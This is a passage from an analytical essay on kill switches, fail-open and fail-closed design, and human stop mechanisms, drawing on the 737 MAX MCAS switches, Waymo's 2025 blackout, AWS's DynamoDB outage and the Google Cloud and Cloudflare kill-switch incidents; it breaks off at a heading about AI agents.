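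The order of steps mattered here too. In a note at the bottom of its checklist, Boeing said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before cutting the power. The US board argued that if the crew had first made full use of their thumb switches, those forces would have stayed manageable even after the cut-out. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a faulty sensor reading. The two accounts are compatible. By the US board's argument, the crew could have recovered, but only if they remembered a note at the end of a checklist while a stall warning shook the column.

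Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that he had no doubt the old switches would have saved the flight. With them, Boeing could have told pilots after the first crash to flip only the switch for automatic trim and keep flying with their thumb switches. Boeing answered that its procedure had always been to flip both, and that the change made the switches match the procedure. A veteran 737 test pilot and a pilots' union spokesman could not think of any procedure that used only one. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, said that a pilot pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force needs something instinctive to do and should not have to choose between switches.

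Moss's point supports making the stop simple, but not making it remove everything. In a classic runaway the motor may be stuck, and pilots have to cut its power. With MCAS the motor worked but was receiving wrong commands, so cutting off the commands would have been enough. Lemme's proposal would have needed a new instruction as well as the old switches, and Boeing had more than four months between the crashes to issue one. After the second crash Boeing worked mainly on MCAS itself, limiting its authority and making it compare both sensors, so that pilots would be less likely to need a stop.

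### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop almost anywhere, and engineers often treat a stationary car as safe. Waymo's cars showed the limits of this assumption when a power cut put out the traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed, and it waits until it gets an answer. The check therefore fails closed, which seems the cautious choice for a heavy vehicle.

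Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Lights began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

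829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. These stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. Waymo points out that some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and that it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car.

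Waymo eventually wanted its cars parked out of the way, but to get there they had to drive through the same dark junctions, so stopping them safely depended on getting through the outage that made stopping necessary. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because the outage had also hit some of its own facilities.

### Why the queue grew

A small example shows how quickly such a check can become overloaded. Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars usually send 8. Nobody waits long. A power cut then raises the rate to 15 a minute, and the queue grows by

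15 − 10 = 5 cars a minute.

After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 15 minutes instead of seconds, even though the number of requests has not quite doubled. In practice the queue's growth would slow down, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

If the company doubles both its fleet and its remote staff, the wait after half an hour is the same, but 300 cars are now blocking junctions. To prevent this, the company would need enough staff for the worst day, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. The alternative is to have the cars request help less often.

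### Two readings of Waymo's repair

Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation less often. It wrote that it had established the confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them to match its current scale. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so staff can respond sooner than they did in December.

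This was arguably a sensible repair. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and Waymo had over 100 million miles of driverless experience. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, so the delay often seems to have added little. A car standing in a junction can hold up a fire engine, so unnecessary waiting is itself a safety problem. A car informed of the blackout also has better information than one that must infer why a light is dark.

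Waymo may instead have removed a human check because it did not scale. The phrase about current scale refers to the size of the fleet, and a larger fleet does not make an individual car better at judging a junction. The new rules also reduce human involvement in blackouts, when other drivers are least predictable. Companies are tempted to remove AI agents' approval prompts for the same reason, that human checks do not scale.

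To decide between these readings, it would help most to know how often remote workers told the car to wait when asked about a dark signal, but Waymo's accounts of the outage do not include that figure. If the workers approved every request, the check was only causing delay. If they refused one in 500, dropping 5,000 requests would let through 10 crossings that a person would have prevented, although most of those would probably end without a collision. The repair looks reasonable on the published evidence, mainly because the harm from waiting was visible and the benefit of the check was not. But the evidence could look the same if the check had been preventing rare accidents.

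Others were more concerned about the size of the fleet. Hoodline (2025) put it at between 800 and 1,000 cars in San Francisco and reported that Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport director, had asked what would happen if an even larger fleet failed all at once in a major earthquake. According to LexisNexis (2025), the automated vehicle safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings wanted operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size. Waymo told the regulator that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

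### Stranded cars in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic, as a police officer explained in a video described by GDN Online. Some were stranded for hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

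Police suspected a system failure. In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that regulators had paused new permits and that the Wuhan service was suspended. Baidu had still not commented on the cause. Without a known cause, we can't tell whether a human check was involved. The Wuhan outage does show that a stationary car can endanger its passengers as well as other people, since passengers in a taxi stopped in a live traffic lane are at risk whether they stay inside or get out.

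Dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Waymo blamed the congestion. A waiting car uses power, so these cars could safely stand still only while they had enough charge to drive away.

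### Design revision and operating experience

MCAS gained its authority through a design revision, before the 737 MAX had carried passengers. Boeing had a real handling problem to solve, and each related change had a reason. The larger stabilizer movements improved handling near a stall, the new column cut-out let MCAS act when it was needed, and the new switches matched the existing procedure. But the people who judged one change did not always know about the others. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual, for example, was thinking of the earlier, weaker version.

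Waymo's cars gained authority through operating experience, which is better evidence than Boeing had. The company had millions of miles on real streets and one evening when its confirmation check had caused harm. Waymo can also restore the confirmations with a software update, but a pilot cannot add a missing switch while the aircraft is diving.

Waymo's cars built up their record while remote workers were available to answer their questions, so the record cannot fully show how the cars would do with less help. Waymo could find out by having its staff review a random sample of the dark junctions that cars now cross without asking, and counting how often they would have said no. Boeing could have run a similar test in 2016 by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without telling them about MCAS, and timing how long they took to stop the 2.5-degree version.

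## Amazon Web Services, 2025: redundant automation that had to be switched off

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and its largest region is a group of data centres in northern Virginia. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault there emptied the address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the thousands of sites and apps that failed or had problems.

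The spare disk unit in Tokyo had failed to take over, whereas the backups at AWS were running and caused trouble twice. Two copies of the same program interfered with each other and erased the addresses, and later an automatic failover system kept taking working equipment out of service. Engineers switched off both the program and the failover system.

### Three programs with one job

Programs look up DynamoDB's address by name, just as people's devices looked up Facebook's. The addresses change constantly as AWS adds equipment or moves traffic away from broken machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), services like DynamoDB keep hundreds of thousands of address records, too many to update by hand.

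AWS divided the work between two programs. The Planner writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic and how much each should get. The Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's address service. Virginia had three Enactors doing the same work independently, each in a separate group of data centres. A single Enactor could be lost when its data centre failed, just when AWS might need it most to send traffic elsewhere.

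Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained the design in a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns by using a lock, a marker that only one of them can hold at a time. Other AWS teams store such locks in DynamoDB, but Howard's team stored its lock in Route 53 to avoid a circular dependency, in which repairing DynamoDB would have required DynamoDB.

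### The race

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first. Howard illustrated this one with invented plan numbers.

One Enactor picked up plan 110 and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It then tried to get the lock, but another Enactor had it, so it waited and tried again. Usually the Enactors share these delays evenly, but this one failed to get the lock several times in a row. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor applied plan 145. It then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.

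At that moment the first Enactor finally replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted plan 110 because it was so old, although it was now in use. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses in Virginia. Anyone who looked up the name received a valid reply with no address in it.

muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can search for every possible order of events. When an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step, the race could not occur. It appeared once the model split these into separate steps, because another Enactor could then act in between.

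AWS built its own model afterwards and found that the original design was correct. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that small later changes to the code had introduced the race, so this was a case of drift. The post also lists five mechanisms that engineers had added to make the system more reliable but that combined to cause the failure, including the multiple Enactors, the lock and the clean-up.

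The Planner's speed also contributed. Most of its plans were for routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited for hours. Howard said that if it had produced fewer plans, the race would never have come to light.

### Why people had to repair it

The Enactors were still running and the Planner was still producing good plans, so the next plan should have quickly restored the addresses to the empty record and kept the outage short.

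A safety feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor installed a plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the previous plan, so that an operator could quickly return to it. Route 53 made both changes or neither. Because the plan in use no longer existed, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle that, so the whole update failed on all three Enactors. Running three copies protected AWS against losing a machine or a data centre, but not against a fault in the code they shared.

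Finding the cause took 50 minutes. Gavin McCullagh, who worked on the response, told Gergely (*How AWS deals with a major outage*, 2025) that a smaller network fault had started in the same minute. An automatic diagnosis tool pointed to the network, and responders focused on that until 12:26 a.m. Hundreds of alarms were going off in Howard's team alone. One identified the real cause, but engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the rest.

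The repair was slow as well, because many of the team's tools worked through the Enactor. The designers had built the Enactor to work without DynamoDB, but they had not prepared for the Enactor itself to fail. The team had also never overwritten these records by hand, because the automation had always done it.

Engineers first forced the right addresses into AWS's internal network, which brought back several internal services and some of the repair tools. To repair the public address record, they stopped the automation so that it could not interfere, deleted the broken entry and created a new one that pointed to an older plan. By 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the addresses.

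### Switching off the automation everywhere

Every AWS region used the same system, so the race condition could have happened in any of them, and engineers disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. AWS confirms this but doesn't give a time. Howard said the engineers finished at 12:38 UTC (5:38 a.m. Pacific).

Switching off the automation left the other regions in a safe state, because the existing addresses stayed in place and customers could still connect. AWS could no longer add capacity automatically, but it plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead. Howard recommended building systems that operators can freeze like this. But in Virginia, freezing the system just after the race condition would have preserved an empty record, so people had to repair the record as well as stop the automation.

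AWS had a tested fix by 22 October and had the automation running again in all regions by 28 October.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The return of DynamoDB caused new problems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and collapsed under the work of reconnecting. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14 a.m. New virtual servers could then start, but another system was far behind in sending out their network settings, so many of them were running before they could communicate.

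AWS's Network Load Balancer uses health checks, which regularly test whether machines respond. Machines that fail a check are removed from service, and those that pass again are put back. At 5:30 a.m., checks began to fail because of the missing network settings, even for healthy machines, so the system repeatedly took machines out of service and put them back.

The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered a larger automatic response, a failover that withdraws the load balancer's capacity in an entire availability zone (one or more data centres that can operate separately from the rest of the region).

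Suppose a service runs in three zones, each at 60 per cent of its capacity. If the failover removes one, the other two run at 90 per cent and customers notice nothing. If it removes a second, the last zone receives 180 per cent of its capacity and has to turn away almost half of the traffic. Removing a zone is the right response when that zone is broken and the others are working, but if the checks are wrong, it can cause an outage when the zones were all working.

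At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failover, which let all the healthy capacity return to service, and the connection errors ended. They left the failover off until 2:09 p.m. If a zone had really failed during those four and a half hours, traffic might have kept going to it.

### How long people took to intervene

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the problem that the intervention addressed. For the server manager, that problem started when DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m.

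| Manual intervention | Pacific time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forced addresses into the internal network | 1:15 a.m. | 1 h 27 min |
| Restored DynamoDB's public addresses | 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| Began throttling and restarting the server manager | 4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min |
| Disabled address automation in all regions | 5:38 a.m. | 5 h 50 min |
| Disabled the load balancers' automatic failover | 9:36 a.m. | 4 h 6 min |

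In the last delay, 1 hour 22 minutes passed before AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and another 2 hours 44 minutes passed before engineers disabled the failover. AWS does not report how long the switch itself took to work, but most of the delay was probably spent diagnosing the problem and deciding that disabling failover would help. That conclusion is not obvious during an outage, because failover normally keeps customers connected.

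### Restarting whatever stops

Redundancy works against anyone who wants a function to stop, unless the engineers have given it a way to recognise a deliberate shutdown.

A process supervisor, which starts other programs and restarts them if they die, is an example of this on a single computer. Many Linux servers use one called systemd, described in the manual page *systemd.service(5)*. When its restart setting is "always", systemd restarts a program that crashes, finishes or gets killed, by default after a tenth of a second.

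Suppose the refund program runs under this setting and an engineer kills it because it is paying the wrong people. Systemd starts it again, and the new process takes the next refund from the queue. At 10 refunds a second, the engineer has prevented about one. Killing it again has the same result, unless the program restarts often enough to reach systemd's restart limit. To stop it properly, the engineer has to run "systemctl stop", which makes systemd end the program without restarting it.

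The manual recommends a milder setting, "on-failure", for programs that run for a long time. An ordinary kill command sends the program a request to exit, and systemd does not restart a program that exits cleanly. If the program doesn't exit, engineers usually force it to end, but systemd counts a forced end as a failure and restarts the program.

Large systems add further layers of automatic recovery. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, restarts programs that fail, keeps a set number of copies running, and moves work off machines that become unavailable. An engineer who wants the work to end has to set that number to zero, because Kubernetes replaces copies that are stopped. AWS offers a similar service for virtual servers. According to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*, the service treats a server that is stopped or shutting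 down as unhealthy and replaces it. Someone who shuts down a server to halt a program may soon have a new server running it. AWS lets users turn this off, and its *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* recommends doing so when investigating a problem or making changes.

The October outage is weaker evidence for this mechanism than the supervisor, because none of the accounts describes an Enactor that came back after engineers had stopped it. The engineers did have to stop the automation before they could safely repair the records, and they had to turn off failover to keep good machines in service, but both switches worked once they decided to use them.

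### The arithmetic of many copies

Even without automatic restarts, many copies are harder to stop than one. Suppose each copy obeys a stop command with probability 0.99, and the copies fail independently. The chance that all n copies stop is

0.99ⁿ.

This is about 90 per cent for 10 copies and about 37 per cent for 100. Adding copies makes the function more likely to keep going, because that needs only one working copy.

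| Copies | At least one works, if each works 99% of the time | All stop, if each obeys 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 97% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 37% |

With 100 copies, on average one ignores the command. If the copies share a queue, that one will keep working through it. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 100, each copy would have to obey 99.99 per cent of the time.

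Sending the command a second time has the same effect, if the two attempts fail independently. Each copy then misses both commands one time in 10,000, and all 100 stop about 99 per cent of the time. But a copy that missed the first command because it had lost its network connection will probably miss the second too, and a supervisor may have restarted other copies in the meantime.

### The case for redundancy, and a redundant stop

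With only one Enactor, this race could not have happened, but AWS would have been unable to redirect traffic whenever that Enactor's data centre failed. Machines break every day at a company of this size, and automation handles most of these failures without customers noticing. AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers* recommends that customers automate repair throughout their systems.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) describes how automation removes a common type of failure but introduces rarer ones that can be much worse. AWS's remedy for the load balancers, a limit on how much capacity one of them can remove during a failover, is more automation. The post does not oppose such remedies, but it argues that engineers also need manual switches, such as the failover switch, and enough experience to know when to use them. Customers were probably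 better off with redundancy that engineers could turn off than with no redundancy.

Engineers can also make the stop redundant, so that any one working route is enough to halt the system. Suppose each of the 100 copies needs permission from two independent services and halts if either withdraws it. If each withdrawal reaches a given copy 99 per cent of the time, independently of the other, all 100 copies stop about 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor that restarts the copies does not defeat the stop, because each new copy also needs permission before it does any work.

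Running two permission services makes the work halt by mistake more often. If each service breaks down once a year and fails closed, there will be about two mistaken halts a year instead of one. The two services must also share no parts, whereas Tokyo's three halts did.

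## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025: two kill switches used in an emergency

In the AWS outage, engineers spent most of their time working out which automation to switch off. When Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, failed on 12 June 2025, its engineers were much quicker and found the cause within 10 minutes. They already had a kill switch, which Google calls a red button, for the faulty code, but they needed another 30 minutes to apply it everywhere. On 5 December, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch they had relied on before.

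### A policy with blank fields

Before Google Cloud serves a request from a customer's program, a system called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Each region runs its own Service Control and policy database, and Google copies policy changes to all the databases almost instantly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's official incident report.

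On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on until every region has one. Knight released its code a few servers at a time, which gave no protection for much the same reason.

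At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value and didn't handle the resulting error, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, found that Spotify and Fitbit were among the affected services.

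### Why the red button took 40 minutes

| Step | Finished after the start |
|---|---|
| Engineers begin investigating | Within 2 minutes |
| Engineers find the cause | Within 10 minutes |
| Red button is ready to roll out | About 25 minutes |
| Red button has reached all regions | Within 40 minutes |

Google diagnosed the problem in ten minutes, much faster than the 50 that AWS needed. But the bad policy had spread in seconds, while the command to ignore it took about 15 minutes to prepare and up to 15 more to spread. Google does not explain either delay. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, suspects that the team had treated the button as its main safety plan for the new code, perhaps expecting it to work faster than it did.

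Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database. Suppose 3,000 programs restart at once and the database can answer 500 requests a second. Most requests time out, and programs that retry immediately keep the database overloaded. If each program waits a random time of up to a minute, the requests arrive at about 50 a second. Service Control did not have this technique, which engineers call randomised backoff and which usually makes the wait longer after each failure. In the region us-central1, engineers had to limit the restarts by hand and send some of the load to other databases, and full recovery took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

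Hochstein suspects that the missing backoff was hard to notice in testing, because systems seldom run under recovery conditions. Google's public status page ran on the equipment that had failed, so the company could not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

### Whether a feature flag would have helped

A feature flag can also turn code off, but new code behind a flag usually starts switched off. With Google's red button, the new check was on everywhere until somebody turned it off. Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, before customers were affected, and promised to put future changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

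Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault did not appear in live service until two weeks after the release. A flag would have limited the damage if the blank policy had arrived while the new check was on for only a few projects, but after two weeks Google might well have turned the check on for everyone. Testing the new code with an incomplete policy would have found the fault, but engineers could have done that without a flag.

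Congdon concludes that kill switches are necessary but no substitute for running new code gradually. On 29 May Google had installed the code gradually without running it. Spreading policy data in stages, another repair on Google's list, may be more useful. A fault confined to one region would do far less harm during the 40 minutes the red button takes.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's kill switch failed less than three weeks after a longer outage. On the day of that outage, Cloudflare's chief executive explained its cause in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). According to Prince, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file used by Bot Management, a feature that scores each request on whether it seems to come from a person or a program. The file grew past the 200 entries that Cloudflare's software could hold, and the software crashed.

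Cloudflare's systems rebuilt this file every five minutes. The permissions change was still reaching the database gradually, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Gradual release normally helps engineers contain a fault, but here it made the fault look like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which shared nothing with its network, also went down by coincidence, and this made an attack seem more likely. Customers began seeing errors at 11:28 UTC, but engineers did not stop the distribution of new files until 14:24, almost three hours later.

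Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's product for telling people from bots, which was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan, acknowledges that in both outages security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal systems failed along with the network, as Facebook's had in 2021.

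One of the repairs Prince promised was more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, an existing one set off the next outage.

### A rule that nobody had switched off before

In early December, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its engineers increased how much of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released the change gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool was not harming anyone, but nobody needed it just then, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch.

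Cloudflare designed the kill switch to disable firewall rules that misbehave. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers had used it in several earlier incidents and followed their written procedure this time too. Some firewall rules block a request, some log it, and "execute" rules run a second set of rules. The testing tool used an execute rule, and nobody had applied the kill switch to one before.

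The switch did skip the rule, as intended. The error came in a later step that gathers the results, which in simplified form works like this:

    if the rule's action is "execute":
        open the rule's execute record
        put the results of the second set of rules in it

Running an execute rule creates an execute record. The switch had prevented the rule from running, so there was no record, but the rule's action was still "execute". The software tried to open the missing record, failed and returned an error code, so the visitor saw a blank page instead of the website. One more condition, checking that the record existed, would have prevented this, but the code had lacked it for years.

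Cloudflare sent the switch through its global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds, rather than the gradual system it was using for the React change. The command went out at 08:47 UTC and had taken full effect by 08:48. It affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its standard firewall rules. Together they accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic.

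An incident was declared at 08:50 after automatic alerts. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The reversal spread through the same fast configuration system as the fault, and just as quickly, so traffic was back to normal a minute later. Most of the 25 minutes therefore passed between the alert and the decision to reverse.

### What earlier successes had tested

Suppose 5 per cent of firewall rules are execute rules and engineers have used the kill switch successfully on 20 rules chosen at random. The chance that none of the 20 was an execute rule is

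0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

There is therefore a 36 per cent chance that a switch that has worked every time has never been used on this kind of rule. The real chance was probably higher, because engineers use the switch on rules that are causing trouble rather than on random ones. Four tests, one each for block, log, skip and execute, would have covered more kinds of rule than 20 successful uses on the same kind.

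Even testing each action once would have caught the error only if engineers had used the right setup, because it occurred only when an execute rule, the older software and the standard rules were combined. Four actions, two software versions and the standard rules being on or off make 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, which is manageable. Ten more yes-or-no settings would raise that to 16,384, too many to test by hand, which is a good reason to try even a familiar switch on a few servers first.

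A power failure at a Google data centre in London in October 2026 had a similar cause. Google Cloud (2026) reports that staff had disconnected one of the site's two main power feeds for repairs when the other failed. The control system should have started the emergency generators. But its sensors measured the voltage on the far side of the open breaker, where the disconnected feed was still live, so it registered a healthy supply and left the generators off. Staff then tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the same false reading blocked the switch. The batteries ran out within minutes. The control system's backup ran the same logic. Testing the generators with both feeds connected would not have exposed the mistake, because it mattered only when one was disconnected.

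### The repairs of 2026

Cloudflare stopped other work where necessary to focus on a repair programme called Code Orange, which it aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and finished in April. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the completion on 1 May. The programme's main technical change was Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, watches for errors and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says Snapstone can handle control flags like the one involved in December.

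Cloudflare also fixed its break-glass access, the emergency routes engineers use when the normal login fails. Only a handful of people had been able to use these routes, which reached only some of the tools. Staff reviewed which tools they would need in an outage and built backup authorisation for 18 key services. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 people.

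A drill can reveal expired credentials and people who do not know the procedure. To reveal a hidden dependency, it also has to cut off whatever the emergency route is meant to replace, as Tokyo's shared disk showed. Cloudflare does not say whether it disabled the normal login for the April drill. Giving more people emergency access also makes more accounts worth stealing, so this access needs close monitoring.

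To guard against drift, Cloudflare wrote a set of engineering rules called the Codex. AI reviewers check code against the rules, and code that may break one needs an extra review by a person. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the software in November. Cloudflare argues that under these rules, the code changes that caused both outages would have been rejected.

That is plausible for new code. But the December mistake was many years old, so a check on changes would have caught it only if the rule had existed when somebody wrote or later edited the code. Cloudflare doesn't say how many violations the AI reviewers miss or how many false alarms they raise. If false alarms are common, engineers may start approving flagged code by habit.

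### How fast a kill switch should spread

Gradual release conflicts with the purpose of a kill switch, which is to stop something everywhere at once. The harm from waiting depends on what the switch is meant to stop.

Suppose an instant switch reaches all servers in one minute. A gradual one reaches 1 per cent at once, 5 per cent after five minutes, 25 per cent after ten, half after fifteen and all of them after twenty. If a feature is breaking all traffic, the gradual switch allows the equivalent of

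5 × (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50) ≈ 16 minutes

of complete outage before the feature is off everywhere. If the switch itself is faulty, though, monitoring can catch the problem in the first stage, when only 1 per cent of servers have it. The table assumes that people need 25 minutes to reverse a faulty instant switch.

| Situation | Loss with an instant switch | Loss with a gradual switch |
|---|---|---|
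| Feature is breaking all traffic and the switch works | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Feature is harmless and the switch works | None | None |
| Feature is harmless and the switch breaks all traffic | 25 minutes | 3 seconds |

Cloudflare's December outage fits the last row of the table, although the switch broke 28 per cent of traffic rather than all of it. Turning off the testing tool slowly would have had almost no downside.

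In the first row, the instant switch saves 15 minutes, so it would have to cause a 25-minute outage of its own in about 60 per cent of uses to cancel the benefit. If the feature is breaking only a tenth of traffic, the switch saves 1.5 minutes, and a 6 per cent chance of a 25-minute outage cancels the benefit. A switch that nobody has tried on a particular kind of rule could easily cause an outage that often.

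Engineers can avoid most of this conflict by testing the kill switch with a gradual rollout on an ordinary day, once for each kind of rule, and saving instant rollout for emergencies. Cloudflare reports that configuration changes are no longer instant "in most cases" but does not say whether kill switches are among the exceptions. In an earlier plan, it described near-instant changes as useful in many cases but rarely necessary, and stopping a feature that is doing serious harm is surely one of the cases where they are necessary.

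Hochstein also worries that Google's plan to spread policy data in stages could cause new kinds of failure, because regions would hold different data while a change is under way. A stop command released in stages has the same drawback, since for a while some servers have stopped and others have not.

### Failing open, and what keeps running

Both companies also decided to let more checks fail open. Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it could still serve requests if a check failed. This seems sensible for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little damage. But Service Control also checks permissions, and letting those checks fail open could expose private data.

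Cloudflare chose the behaviour separately for each product. If new configuration is unreadable, the software first tries to use the last version that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, depending on whether serving traffic with reduced protection is better than serving none. In November, some customers' websites had in effect failed closed by accident. Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people too.

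These choices keep websites online, but they can make a feature or an action harder to stop. If an engineer disables a feature by sending new configuration and a server cannot read it, a server that fails stale will keep running the feature. If a check is the only thing that can block an action, failing open leaves no way to stop it. A stop command therefore needs a different default from ordinary settings, or at least a way to confirm that every server has applied it.

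The choice between failing open and failing closed also mattered in a Google outage on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud reports that a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety-filtering service for its Gemini AI models, and customers received error messages for almost two hours. The filter had in effect failed closed. If it had failed open, customers would have kept their service, but the models would have answered without a safety filter. Google's planned repairs included mandatory validation checks during releases, which suggests that its promises after June 2025 had not yet made configuration changes safe everywhere.

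### Later outages

One of Cloudflare's repairs caused another outage while the repairs were still under way. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had been removing these blocks by hand when customers asked, and engineers automated the process to make it safer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new program was supposed to request a list of only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, and the program began deleting them all.

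The program ran for 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 22 a minute. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken over three hours. An instant change could have withdrawn them all before anyone responded. The gradual pace seems to have come from how the program worked through its list, not from the planned safeguards, which were not ready. Undoing the damage took much longer than stopping the program. Some customers restored their own service through the control panel, but engineers had to work on about 300 blocks and finished more than four hours after the shutdown.

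Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that a known risk remains until its repair is in place, even while people are working hard on it. The February outage therefore does not show that the finished repairs failed. It does support Hochstein's proposal that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix something minor or a part meant to improve reliability. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein also warns against treating two outages close together as a sign of decline, because random events often cluster. The outages' common cause is more informative than their timing. In both November and December, a bad configuration change reached the whole network within seconds.

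Evidence from after April 2026 is encouraging but limited. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's control panel and some of its programming interfaces had a partial outage, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), which relays the company's status notices. The outage was smaller than the two in 2025 because it did not affect stored web content or security at the edge of the network. A day earlier, some customers' changes to firewall rules, including rules that block particular kinds of visitor, had been slow to take effect. The notices do not give a cause for either problem. An affected customer who needed to block an attack on 25 November would have had to wait, even though Cloudflare's network was still running.

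## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: fewer approvals and failed attempts to stop

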